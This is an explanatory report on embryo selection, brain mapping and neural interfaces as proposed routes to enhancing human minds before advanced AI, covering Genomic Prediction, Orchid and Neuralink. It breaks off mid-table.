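# Companies and research groups pursuing embryo selection, connectomics and neural interfaces in the 2020s

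## Three ways to enhance or copy human minds

Companies and research groups are working on three technologies that might change what human minds can do. Fertility companies rank embryos by their genes before a pregnancy begins. Neuroscientists map the wiring of brains, and some hope to run such a map on a computer. Device makers put electrodes in or on the brain to let a person control a machine by thought. Most of this work has medical or scientific aims, such as preventing disease, understanding the brain or helping people with paralysis.

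Some people fear that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, before anyone knows how to make it safe. They hope that more capable people would handle the problem better. A human-first route is a way to make human minds more capable, or to run them on computers, before AI built from scratch surpasses people.

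### The human-first idea

The argument starts from the alignment problem, the task of building an AI whose goals stay compatible with human interests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the problem is solvable but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it. Many AI researchers hope to hand alignment research to AI systems. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to solve a problem that defeats the best scientists would already be dangerous, and that nobody could reliably check its proposals. They call humans "pre-aligned" because even an enhanced person would have much the same brain and basic social motives as everyone else.

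Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human intelligence mostly to improve judgement. Alchemists felt that they were close to making gold and could not tell that feeling from real knowledge. Humanity survived that mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a similar mistake with superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They think people a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and know when a plan would work.

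Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan to enhance researchers would require governments to stop frontier AI development first, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades and would lose a race against AI companies. They also call the plan very uncertain and accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab by an enhanced group.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, set a target of many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the average. Human intelligence amplification means any method of raising people's ability to solve hard problems. Seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points above the mean. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody alive has. The figure is a guess about how hard AI alignment is, and no experiment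 supports it.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025) also makes a more general argument. Few people believe that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk from AGI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence probably helps. TsviBT admits that this is no proof. The argument treats intelligence as a single quantity and leaves out who would gain the extra ability and what they would do with it.

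That omission matters because clever people also build AI. TsviBT's companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons enhancement might make things worse. Brilliant people would greatly speed up speculative AGI research, which depends heavily on difficult new ideas. They would help less with regulation, which depends more on explaining the danger, persuading officials and negotiating. Money and status already draw talented people into AI companies, and enhanced people might follow them. Nobody has data on which effect would be larger. People also dispute whether enhancement could arrive in time, though TsviBT sees a substantial chance that it could.

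*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, distinguishes two hopes for copying human minds. One is that a computer copy of a human brain would be a powerful AI that already had human values. The other is that society could run many copies of people it trusts during the most dangerous years.

### Choosing embryos

Doctors performing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) give hormones that make the ovaries ripen several eggs at once, then collect the eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. Many couples have several embryos and have them transferred one at a time. Around the fifth day, an embryologist can perform a biopsy by removing a few cells from the trophectoderm, the outer layer that later forms the placenta. The clinic usually freezes the embryo while a laboratory reads the DNA in those cells.

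Clinics adopted this procedure for older tests, which look for missing or extra chromosomes or for diseases caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. The share of IVF cycles with genetic testing rose from 14% in 2014 to 44% in 2019, according to *The use of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2024) by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body for US fertility specialists. Newer tests cover a much wider range of traits, from heart disease to depression and intelligence (Live Science, 2026).

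Those traits have no single gene behind them. Thousands of genetic variants each make a tiny difference, and researchers estimate the differences by comparing the DNA of very many people with their measured traits or medical records. A polygenic score adds the estimates up:

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and βᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy. The number of variants, n, often runs from thousands to millions, according to *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, a page from Herasight, which sells such scores. Polygenic embryo screening means ranking a couple's embryos by these scores before choosing one to transfer.

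Embryo selection appeals to people who want smarter humans because it needs no theory of intelligence. It is enough to know that people who carry a variant tend to score slightly higher, without knowing what the variant does in the brain. Relying on correlation is also the method's weakness, because a variant can be associated with a trait through family background or ancestry, and a genetic score built on one ancestry group predicts less well in others.

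Fertility doctors have not accepted the practice. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) rules out selection for nonmedical traits. In December 2025 ASRM announced another report, which concluded that even screening for disease was not ready for clinical use.

Embryo selection as sold today gives parents only a small shift in a predicted trait, because they can choose only among the combinations of their own DNA in one batch of embryos. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern put the upper limit at about nine IQ points for the best of ten embryos. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey from the Berkeley Genomics Project, uses "strong" only for methods that could add 30 IQ points or more, or greatly reduce the risk of several diseases, which excludes simple selection among a normal number of embryos.

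In the 2024 overview, TsviBT assumed that a given increase in the best existing genetic score for IQ would raise IQ itself by only about a third as much. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would then add 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points. Ordinary embryo selection falls far short of a ten-standard-deviation increase, so laboratories would have to edit many variants or put cells through repeated rounds of selection, then turn the resulting cell into a healthy baby. That last step is unsolved because the cell also needs the right epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. The child would then need about two decades to grow up before doing any research.

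### Mapping brains

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses that connect them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead animal's brain and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people then correct its mistakes.

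Complete maps of neural wiring exist only for very small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) counted about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, along with complete maps of the adult fruit fly's brain. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A human sample similar in size to the mouse one contained some 16,000 identified cells, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its neurons.

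The larger ambition is whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It might copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would remember the event if the person did, and otherwise would lack the memory for the same reason as the person.

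A connectome is a much better starting point for copying a mind than a diary, but it records only the brain's structure at one moment. Electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse and very little of its chemistry, so the connectome doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or, often, which signalling molecules it uses. Modellers need recordings from living brains to work these out, and they seldom have recordings and a connectome from the same animal.

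Learning is even harder to model, because a brain changes its connections over minutes, days and years, while preserved tissue captures only one moment. Most models therefore keep synapse strengths fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories. A copy of a scientist that could not learn would be of little use for years of work on alignment.

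The memo also casts doubt on running emulations of trusted people in large numbers. It estimates that one emulation at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, mainly because storing the state of every synapse takes so much memory. At the middle of that range, 1% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 would run about twenty people. The estimate is based on today's methods and could fall, but the first copies would still be a small group. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, and the memo predicts AGI well before that.

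People who fear AGI also disagree about whether anyone should pursue whole brain emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a finished emulation would be an aligned or mostly aligned AGI, but argues that research towards it would still harm humanity. TsviBT worries that a half-understood brain model might teach AI developers something important long before it could reproduce a person. Most of the scientists involved have nearer-term goals. Zanichelli and colleagues list a better understanding of memory and perception, and faster testing of treatments for brain disorders, alongside the possible benefit for AI alignment.

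### Connecting brains to machines

A brain-computer interface is a device that records brain activity, and sometimes stimulates the brain, to exchange signals with a computer. In the implants most relevant to this report, a surgeon places electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls movement, where they pick up the brief electrical pulses that nearby neurons use to signal.

Software must learn to decode the raw signal before a computer can use it. During calibration, the user tries to move a hand towards a target on a screen, or imagines doing so, while the system records which neurons fire and how often. The software learns which firing patterns go with which intended movements. It then estimates the intended movement from new activity many times a second and moves a cursor to match. Speech decoders work the same way, but estimate sounds or words instead of movements.

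A neural interface can restore typing, conversation or control of a computer to someone who cannot move or speak. It gives them a new way to act on their thoughts but does not change how they think. Most healthy people can already act on their thoughts with their hands and voice.

In *We have to Upgrade* (2023), the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb presented interfaces as a neglected form of AI safety work. One appeal is that an implant could help adults who are already alive. TsviBT is much more doubtful, because nobody knows what signals a computer should send into a brain to make it better at solving problems. The 2024 overview instead suggests using electrodes to link distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, and letting the neurons learn to use the connection.

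The evidence for this idea is that white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's. TsviBT infers that communication between brain regions may limit how well people think. But larger brains need longer wires anyway, so the comparison only weakly supports the claim that extra wiring would make anyone more intelligent.

The hardware is also far off. TsviBT estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes tend to kill more neurons than they record. Patients with severe paralysis may accept that damage from a few thousand contacts, but nobody could accept it from millions. A link between two people might need only about a hundredth as many connections, but it is unclear how much it would add to ordinary conversation.

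### Who has a link to AI concerns

Embryo selection, connectomics and neural interfaces also have medical and scientific uses, so an organisation's work on them is weak evidence of its view of AI.

Some organisations explicitly link their aims to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, opened a 2026 grant round for human self-enhancement and empowerment (HSEE) and described enhancement as "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, made a similar link in *Advancing Safe AI Neurotech BCI and WBE for AI Alignment*, which presents brain emulation as a way to understand human nature well enough to align AI.

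Others receive money from people who have such an aim. TsviBT, who advised on the HSEE round, listed wanted projects in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), including work on stem cell culture, statistical genetics and microfluidics (the handling of tiny amounts of liquid). A laboratory could accept such a grant to study how eggs form and have no opinion about AGI, so the grant is evidence only of what the funder hopes for.

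Some organisations are merely cited by people worried about AI, and may not share the purpose of those arguments or even know about them. TsviBT, for example, points to embryo-screening companies as proof that reprogenetics is already in use, in this case to lower the risk of disease. Reprogenetics is genetic and reproductive technology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children.

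The following sections use this distinction to classify each organisation, based on its own statements and known funders. They attribute any further hopes to the people who hold them.

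## 2017–2023: The first companies to score embryos for common diseases

Two American companies brought polygenic embryo screening into fertility clinics. Genomic Prediction, which sells its tests under the name LifeView, started in 2017. Orchid began selling its embryo reports in December 2023. Both describe their work as disease prevention, and neither gives parents an embryo's predicted IQ.

### Genomic Prediction

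Genomic Prediction dates its incorporation to 1 May 2017. Its founders were Nathan Treff, an IVF diagnostics specialist with type 1 diabetes; Laurent Tellier, a Danish bioinformatician; and Stephen Hsu, a physicist who was then vice president for research at Michigan State University. Treff became chief scientific officer and Tellier became chief executive. Hsu and Tellier had both been closely involved in a Chinese project to sequence the genomes of mathematical geniuses and look for the genetic basis of IQ, according to *Eugenics 2.0*, a 2017 article in MIT Technology Review.

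The company's predictions relied on large collections of genetic data. In July 2017, two months after the company was incorporated, the UK Biobank, a medical research project, gave scientists genetic data and medical records for 500,000 people, with about 800,000 variants measured in each person. Hsu and Tellier used the data to build a height predictor from 20,000 variants, which they said was mostly accurate to within three or four centimetres. Hsu also tried to predict years of schooling, a rough stand-in for intelligence, and got a much weaker result.

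Hsu had argued in a 2014 essay that embryo selection could raise a child's IQ by 15 points, but the company planned to flag only "outliers", meaning embryos at the high-risk end of the range for a disease. It hoped eventually to flag embryos with a predicted IQ below 70 or a predicted adult height under 4 feet 10 inches. Hsu expected that selection for high IQ would become possible but said the company would not offer it. This limit was the company's choice, since the same DNA data can be used to score embryos for any trait. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) quotes his remark that people would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT.

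When LeMieux, of the trade magazine GEN, asked why the company began, Hsu said that embryo selection had always looked like one of the best early uses of genetic prediction because it could help families have a healthy child. Hsu, a founder of the company, has a long-standing personal interest in intelligence, but the aim he gave is medical and has no stated connection to AI.

Genomic Prediction declined to name its first investors in 2017. BriefGlance's *Founder Returns to Helm of Controversial Gene-Screening Firm* (2026) reports that the company's only recorded funding round raised $4.5 million in 2019 and was led by Nimble Ventures. Some reports name Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as an investor, but the evidence is thin and the investment remains unconfirmed. Mother Jones (2026) ties Altman to a different company, Preventive, which launched in 2025 to work on embryo editing.

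The first child from the company's polygenic screening was a girl named Aurea, born in 2020. Her father, Rafal Smigrodzki, is a neurologist. WHYY's *Startup offers genetic testing that promises to predict healthiest embryo* describes her as a lively toddler, but the health of one small child is little evidence of how well a test for diseases of middle age works. By 2025 the company charged $3,250 to screen five embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

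### Reading DNA from a few cells

For years the main obstacle was the small size of the sample. A biopsy takes five to ten cells. Five cells hold about 30 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, too little for ordinary laboratory methods, as Orchid's founder explained in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Orchid founder Noor Siddiqui on whole genome embryo screening giving IVF parents* (2025). The laboratory first has to amplify the DNA by using enzymes to copy it many times.

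Many errors start at this step. Every cell carries two versions of each stretch of DNA, one from each parent, and the enzymes may copy one version far more than the other. If they fail to copy one version at all, an embryo with one copy of a variant will appear to have none or two, and reading the DNA more carefully afterwards cannot recover the missing version. The enzymes also occasionally miscopy the DNA, and an early mistake is repeated in later copies.

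The cheaper way to read the amplified DNA is with a genotyping array, a chip covered with short DNA probes that each match one form of a known variant. The embryo's DNA sticks to the probes that match it, and a scanner measures how brightly each spot glows. In 2010, before Genomic Prediction existed, Treff published a way to amplify DNA from a single cell and check its chromosomes with an array.

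An array covers only the positions its designers chose. Software imputes many of the others, which means it guesses them from patterns in a reference group of fully sequenced people. The scanner can misread a spot if the signal is faint or uneven. Imputation adds more errors, especially when the reference group contains few people of the family's ancestry.

The parents' DNA can correct many of these errors. A child inherits long blocks of DNA from each parent, so a laboratory that has sequenced both parents in detail needs only scattered readings from the embryo to work out which blocks it received. In 2015 a team led by Matthew Rabinowitz, chief executive of the testing company Natera, and Jay Shendure of the University of Washington reconstructed embryo genomes this way and confirmed the results after the babies were born. In 2017 Rabinowitz thought the laboratory problem was solved but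 the polygenic predictions were not ready and could be "largely misleading".

Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly every position instead of a chosen list. A machine reads millions of short fragments, and software matches them to a reference genome. Orchid advertised 30-fold coverage of more than 99% of the genome from four to six cells, meaning it read each position about 30 times on average. This coverage is less reliable for amplified DNA, because all 30 reads may descend from a couple of original molecules. An early copying error can then appear in many reads and look like a real mutation. Regions that amplified poorly get few reads or none.

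Both methods also assume that the biopsied cells match the rest of the embryo. Some embryos are mosaics, with different chromosomes in different cells, and the sample comes from the layer that forms the placenta.

Sequencing has a clear advantage over arrays for rare diseases. It can find de novo mutations, which are absent from both parents and sometimes cause severe developmental disorders. An array has no probe for a mutation nobody has seen before. The advantage is much smaller for polygenic scores, which mostly add up common variants that an array can measure or impute. Scattered reading errors also barely change a score that sums thousands of tiny effects, whereas one such error in a single-gene test could lead a couple to discard a healthy embryo.

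### Orchid

Noor Siddiqui founded Orchid in San Francisco in 2019 after winning a fellowship funded by the investor Peter Thiel. She had earlier worked as an AI researcher at Stanford, applying deep learning to genomics and medical images, according to Clearer Thinking.

Orchid launched its whole-genome report on 5 December 2023 at clinics in Los Angeles, Chicago, Miami, Austin and other cities. Couples waited about three weeks for results and then went through them with a genetic counsellor. Newsio (2023) put the company's funding at $12 million, from investors including Prometheus Fund and Refactor Capital. YesPress' *Orchid reads the whole book* gives a later total of $16.5 million and lists Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, among the backers.

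YesPress gives the price as $2,500 per embryo. At that rate, five embryos would cost $12,500, nearly four times Genomic Prediction's charge. Al-Sibai's *Designer Baby Mama* reports a starting price of about $22,500, which would cover nine embryos at $2,500 each.

Orchid tests for more than 1,200 single-gene conditions. It also calculates polygenic scores for illnesses such as bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and obesity, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Slashdot's *Inside the Silicon Valley Push to Breed Super-Babies*. Orchid told Mother Jones that it does not screen for IQ, though it does screen for intellectual disability and autism. Single damaging mutations cause many intellectual disabilities, and finding one does not rank the healthy embryos by predicted IQ.

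The best-known reported customer is Elon Musk. *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies*, a Washington Post article by Dwoskin, Torbati and Tiku, named him as a user of embryo prediction services. Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, attributes the claim that Musk and Shivon Zilis, an executive at his brain-implant company Neuralink, used Orchid to two people close to the company. The Futurism article adds that Musk was reportedly screening for superior intelligence, which does not fit Orchid's account of its product. The evidence doesn't show that Musk invested in Orchid or that his reported use of its service had anything to do with AI.

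### The expected gain from choosing the best embryo

A short calculation gives the likely benefit for a trait such as IQ. If σ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population and r² is the share of its variation that the polygenic score explains, then predicted trait values have a standard deviation of σ × r across the population.

A couple's embryos vary less than that. Each embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores plus a random part determined by which half of each parent's DNA it received. If couples do not pair up by genetic score, these two parts contribute equally to the variance in the population. One couple's embryos share the same parental average, so only the random part differs between them. That part has half the population's variance, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the standard deviation among siblings is σ × r × 1/√2.

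The last quantity is how far the best of n random draws tends to lie above the average. Call it mₙ, the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected gain over an average embryo is:

Gain = σ × r × (1/√2) × mₙ

IQ has a standard deviation of 15. For a score that explains 5% of the variation, r is √0.05, or 0.224. For five embryos, mₙ is 1.163:

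15 × 0.224 × 0.707 × 1.163 ≈ 2.8 IQ points

Extra embryos help less and less, and a couple with only two gets about half the benefit of a couple with five:

| Embryos available | mₙ | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 3.7 |

By the same formula, even a perfect score, one that explained all the variation in IQ, would give only about 12 points with five embryos, fewer than Hsu's 15. No genetic score can be perfect, because genes do not account for all of the variation.

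Many couples have few embryos to choose from. About 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the woman is 35, and about 60% when she is 40. A 40-year-old woman with five embryos would have about two suitable for transfer, and choosing between them would give an expected gain of 1.3 points.

The top-ranked embryo may also fail to become a baby. Clinics that follow a ranking transfer the best embryo first and go down the list until one leads to a live birth. The second-best of five has an expected gain of only 1.2 points, and the third is expected to be average. If every transfer had an even chance of success, the average gain among couples who eventually had a child from five embryos would be about 1.6 points instead of 2.8.

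### What the simulations and real families showed

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested this reasoning on simulated embryos in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Cell, 2019). For height, they used 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples and random pairings of the same people. For intelligence, they used data on 919 young Greek men, paired at random as if they were couples. They then simulated 10 or 50 embryos per pair, using a computer to shuffle the pair's DNA as reproduction does.

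Their score for IQ came from a study of 234,569 people and explained 4.3% of the variation among the Greek men. Choosing the top-scoring embryo gave an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos, the typical number from an IVF cycle, and about 3 points with ten. The formula gives 2.6 and 3.4. For height, where the score explained 24.3% of the variation, the gains were about 2.5 and 3 centimetres.

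These are averages, and the result for any one child is far less certain. Karavani and colleagues considered a generous case with ten embryos and a genetic score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ. They also assumed that the score and the parents' own IQs together captured all the genetic influence on IQ. The selected child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

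To test the height score, the researchers took 28 large families, with an average of almost ten adult children each, and treated the siblings in each family as a single batch of embryos. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families and was shorter than the family average in 5. The average gain was still close to what the theory predicted, but the score was a poor guide to any one child's height. The researchers did not compare siblings' scores for IQ with their actual IQs.

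The IQ estimate could also be too high because part of a score's predictive power in the general population comes from picking up ancestry or the home that the parents create. All of a couple's embryos share both, which the formula does not reflect. Within-family validation, which tests whether a score predicts differences between siblings, removes most of that effect, but the 4.3% came from unrelated men. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* lists this among the reasons to expect smaller gains in practice.

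Selecting for several traits at once reduces the gain in each. With four genetically unrelated, equally weighted traits, each gain is halved. Selection can also have side effects when traits are genetically related. Variants associated with higher IQ, for example, are also associated, on average, with higher risks of autism and anorexia. Astral Codex Ten argues that this probably matters little to parents, since few would regret having a clever child over a slightly higher risk of anorexia.

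A more accurate polygenic score would raise the estimate. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families using a predictor accuracy projected from theory and found a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, which is still consistent with the limited utility that Karavani and colleagues reported. By comparison, one person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. This comparison slightly understates the gain, because test noise averages out over many children and a real shift of 6 points would not.

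### Disease risk and the embryo health score

These figures don't measure how well Genomic Prediction's disease tests work, and Carmi Lab warns against using the Cell paper to judge them. IQ rises in step with its score, but a person either develops a disease or does not, so a modest shift in the score can change the risk by a lot or a little, depending on the family's baseline.

The result also depends on how parents use the scores (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021, *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*). Most couples have no embryo with an extremely high score, so rejecting only such embryos changes nothing for them. Always choosing the embryo with the lowest risk changes the outcome far more often. Genomic Prediction's original plan to flag outliers resembled the weaker strategy. In *What's the use?*, a commentary on the research, Fletcher,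 Wu and Lu (2021) concluded that selecting against conditions involving many genes would bring few benefits.

Genomic Prediction later added the Embryo Health Score, which ranks every embryo by its combined predicted risk of several conditions, including heart disease, diabetes, some cancers and some mental illnesses. The score weights the conditions by their effects on length and quality of life, so parents do not have to decide for themselves how to weigh a lower cancer risk against a higher risk of heart attack. The laboratory calculates it from the same biopsy as the older chromosome and single-gene tests.

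One argument for a combined score is that lowering one risk seldom raises another. Astral Codex Ten found that most genetic correlations between diseases in the company's table were zero or positive, so selecting against one disease would usually leave the risk of others unchanged or lower it too. Gallstones were the exception, being negatively correlated with high blood pressure and an underactive thyroid.

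Companies can describe the benefit as a relative or an absolute reduction in risk. In Astral Codex Ten's example from Genomic Prediction, the average person has a 30% chance of developing type 2 diabetes, and a child from the lowest-risk embryo of five has a 20% chance:

- Absolute reduction: 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points
- Relative reduction: 10 ÷ 30 ≈ 33%

Ten couples would have to select against diabetes to prevent one case on average. At $3,250 a couple, that is $32,500 per case, before the cost of IVF. Elsewhere, the essay uses a 12-percentage-point reduction in risk and gets about $27,000. Either amount might be good value to a couple who are having IVF anyway.

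The relative figure is always bigger because it divides the reduction by the starting risk, which is less than 100%. For rare diseases it is much bigger. If selection cut a 1% risk by the same third, the risk would fall to 0.67%, and 300 couples would have to select embryos this way to prevent one case. A company could truthfully advertise "33% lower risk" for both diseases.

All these numbers also depend on scores developed in adults working equally well in embryos, which researchers can test only by waiting. People typically learn that they have type 2 diabetes at about 45, and Aurea turned six in 2026. Researchers can already measure how much the scores of real embryos differ. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* looked at breast cancer scores in embryos from couples who were already testing for a serious inherited condition, and found that the differences were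 usually modest. The embryo with the best score ranked only about 10 to 12 points better than the embryo chosen for its appearance under a microscope, and nobody knows whether that would change a child's health.

### The two companies in 2025 and 2026

Genomic Prediction's refusal to report IQ became less important in 2025, when it partnered with Nucleus, a newer genetic-testing company. Genomic Prediction still reported only health risks, but parents could send their raw embryo data to Nucleus for an IQ prediction. That year Herasight, another new competitor, accused Genomic Prediction of quoting accuracy figures from unrelated people instead of siblings. Herasight also said that Orchid had included age in its Alzheimer's predictor, which makes a predictor look more accurate but doesn't help parents choose between embryos, since they are all the same age.

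The partnership ended up in court after Treff left for Nucleus. Genomic Prediction sued them both, alleging that they had taken trade secrets, including its methods for reading embryo DNA. *Ex-Exec Accused Of Stealing IVF Co.'s Trade Secrets* (Baranauckas, 2025) appears to describe this lawsuit, reporting that a company accused its co-founder of quitting abruptly and wiping a work laptop. Manatt, the law firm that defended Treff and Nucleus, argued that Treff had resigned over financial instability and a toxic workplace. Judge Susan Wigenton denied an injunction because Genomic Prediction had not shown that it was likely to win or that it faced irreparable harm, but her ruling did not decide the underlying dispute.

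In March 2026 three patients filed a second case, the proposed class action *Anderson et al. v. Genomic Prediction, Inc. et al* (2026), over the company's older business of testing embryos for missing or extra chromosomes. They allege that the company advertised 98–99% accuracy and better pregnancy rates without good evidence, and that such tests lead patients to discard embryos that could have become healthy babies. The complaint does not challenge the polygenic scores, but it is relevant to them because the polygenic test depends on the same biopsies, and a chromosome result that wrongly rules out an embryo leaves fewer to rank.

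Genomic Prediction also changed its leadership twice in early 2026. In February it hired Santiago Munné, a pioneer of embryo testing, as chief scientific officer (Genomic Prediction, 2026). Kelly Ketterson was then chief executive, but Tellier returned to that job on 14 April (Genomic Prediction, *Laurent C.A. Melchior Tellier Returns to Original Role as CEO*, 2026). Hsu remained a director. BriefGlance noted that the business database Tracxn had listed the company as defunct weeks earlier. Tellier's return suggests that the listing was wrong or premature, though the small company, with one known funding round and two lawsuits, was clearly under strain.

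In 2026, Orchid was still selling whole-genome reports and saying it did not screen for IQ. Pebblebed, one of its investors, describes the company as part of standard care at fertility clinics, but professional societies have not recognized polygenic screening as standard care.

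## 2016–2023: Neural interface companies build their devices

Elon Musk and eight scientists and engineers founded Neuralink in 2016 to build implants that connect the brain to a computer. The first device is for people with paralysis, but Musk started the company because of AI, as he explained in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (April 2017). He considered genetics, the approach of the embryo-screening companies, too slow because the children would first have to grow up.

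### Musk's argument for a faster link

Musk expected AI to far surpass human intelligence and had given up trying to persuade people not to build it. He feared that a small group would monopolise it, or that nobody could control it. He wanted to make AI part of each person, as an extra layer of the brain. It would work with the cortex much as the cortex works with the older regions behind hunger and fear, and people would experience the AI's ideas as their own.

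Musk thought the main obstacle was that "communication bandwidth is extremely slow, particularly output". People using phones send information with two thumbs, and he expected a fast AI to act on its own instead of waiting for them. He thought people would end up like house cats unless they succeeded in "figuring out some way to be symbiotic and merge with AI". He imagined billions of people with AI extensions making decisions together, so that no single person or machine could dominate. His plan was a human-first route because he wanted the interface to arrive before superintelligent AI was far along.

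Tim Urban, who writes Wait But Why, objected that a computer would still think far faster than the person connected to it. Musk agreed that bandwidth would not solve every problem but thought increasing it was a step in the right direction. mdserruya later disputed even that in the essay *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, arguing that bonobos and humans take in and send out information at about the same rate, so something other than bandwidth must explain why humans are cleverer.

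The plan also depends on the AI having acceptable goals. A fast link to a badly aligned AI would give the AI fast access to the person too, and Musk did not explain why the person would stay in charge.

Neuralink described a narrower purpose to doctors and regulators. Its first technical paper, *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019), discusses only research and medical treatment. The UK's Health Research Authority lists a later Neuralink trial as a study of safety and function in up to seven people with conditions such as tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). Participants would use signals from the motor cortex to control a cursor or virtual keyboard. In 2023, Dongjin Seo, Neuralink's vice president of engineering, said the main short-term goal was to help paralysed people communicate by text, according to Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected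 Elon Musk’s bid to test brain chips in humans*.

Musk saw implants for disabled patients as the first step towards implants for healthy people. In 2017 he guessed that healthy people could use one in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients. In December 2026, near the end of that period, Neuralink was still testing its implants in patients.

### From a spike to a moving cursor

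Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, and one electrode often picks up spikes from several cells at once. The signal is only millionths of a volt, so a chip inside the implant amplifies it. The chip in Musk's paper multiplied the voltage by about 140 to 930 and measured it 19,300 times a second.

Software then detects spikes in the measurements. Neuralink found that a lenient threshold worked better for control than a strict one, even though it let through about one false spike every five seconds on each electrode. A strict threshold would reject most of the noise but also miss real spikes. The software also skips spike sorting, the slow process of working out which neuron produced each spike, because decoders lose little accuracy without it.

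Counting spikes inside the implant greatly reduces the data it has to send. At the 2019 chip's settings, the raw signal from 1,024 electrodes would be almost 200 million bits a second, far too much for Bluetooth. The implant in Neuralink's *Pager Plays MindPong* (2021) instead sends one spike count per electrode every 25 milliseconds, or about 41,000 small numbers a second.

A computer outside the body turns the counts into movement. Many neurons in the motor cortex are directionally tuned, meaning they fire most before movement in one preferred direction. The decoder gives each count a weight and adds up the results to get a horizontal speed:

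vₓ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here cᵢ is the number of spikes on one electrode during a recent period, and wᵢ is how much each spike pushes the cursor right. A negative weight pushes it left. Neuralink's decoder used several periods for each electrode, from the last 25 milliseconds to the last 250. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed.

Suppose there are only two electrodes, with weights of +2 and −2 centimetres per second for each spike. If the first electrode records three spikes and the second records one, the speed is 6 − 2 = 4 centimetres per second to the right. The cursor moves one millimetre in 25 milliseconds, and then the computer repeats the calculation with new counts.

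The weights come from calibration. For a monkey, the software finds the weights that best predict the animal's real joystick movements. A paralysed person imagines guiding a cursor that moves to targets by itself. Researchers in BrainGate, an academic consortium, had already shown that this works because the motor cortex stays tuned to intended movement after paralysis. But the signals change over time, so decoders need recalibration.

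### Six ways to reach the nervous system

The companies mostly agree on this sequence but disagree about where to put the electrodes. Electrodes inside the cortex can record individual spikes, but they damage tissue. Electrodes on its surface or in a blood vessel do less damage but record the combined activity of thousands of neurons.

| Device | Position | Electrodes | Surgery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
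| Utah array (Blackrock Neurotech) | In the cortex, on stiff needles | About 100 per array | Surgeon opens the skull; a connector usually passes through the skin | Scarring can weaken the signal, and the connector can let in infection |
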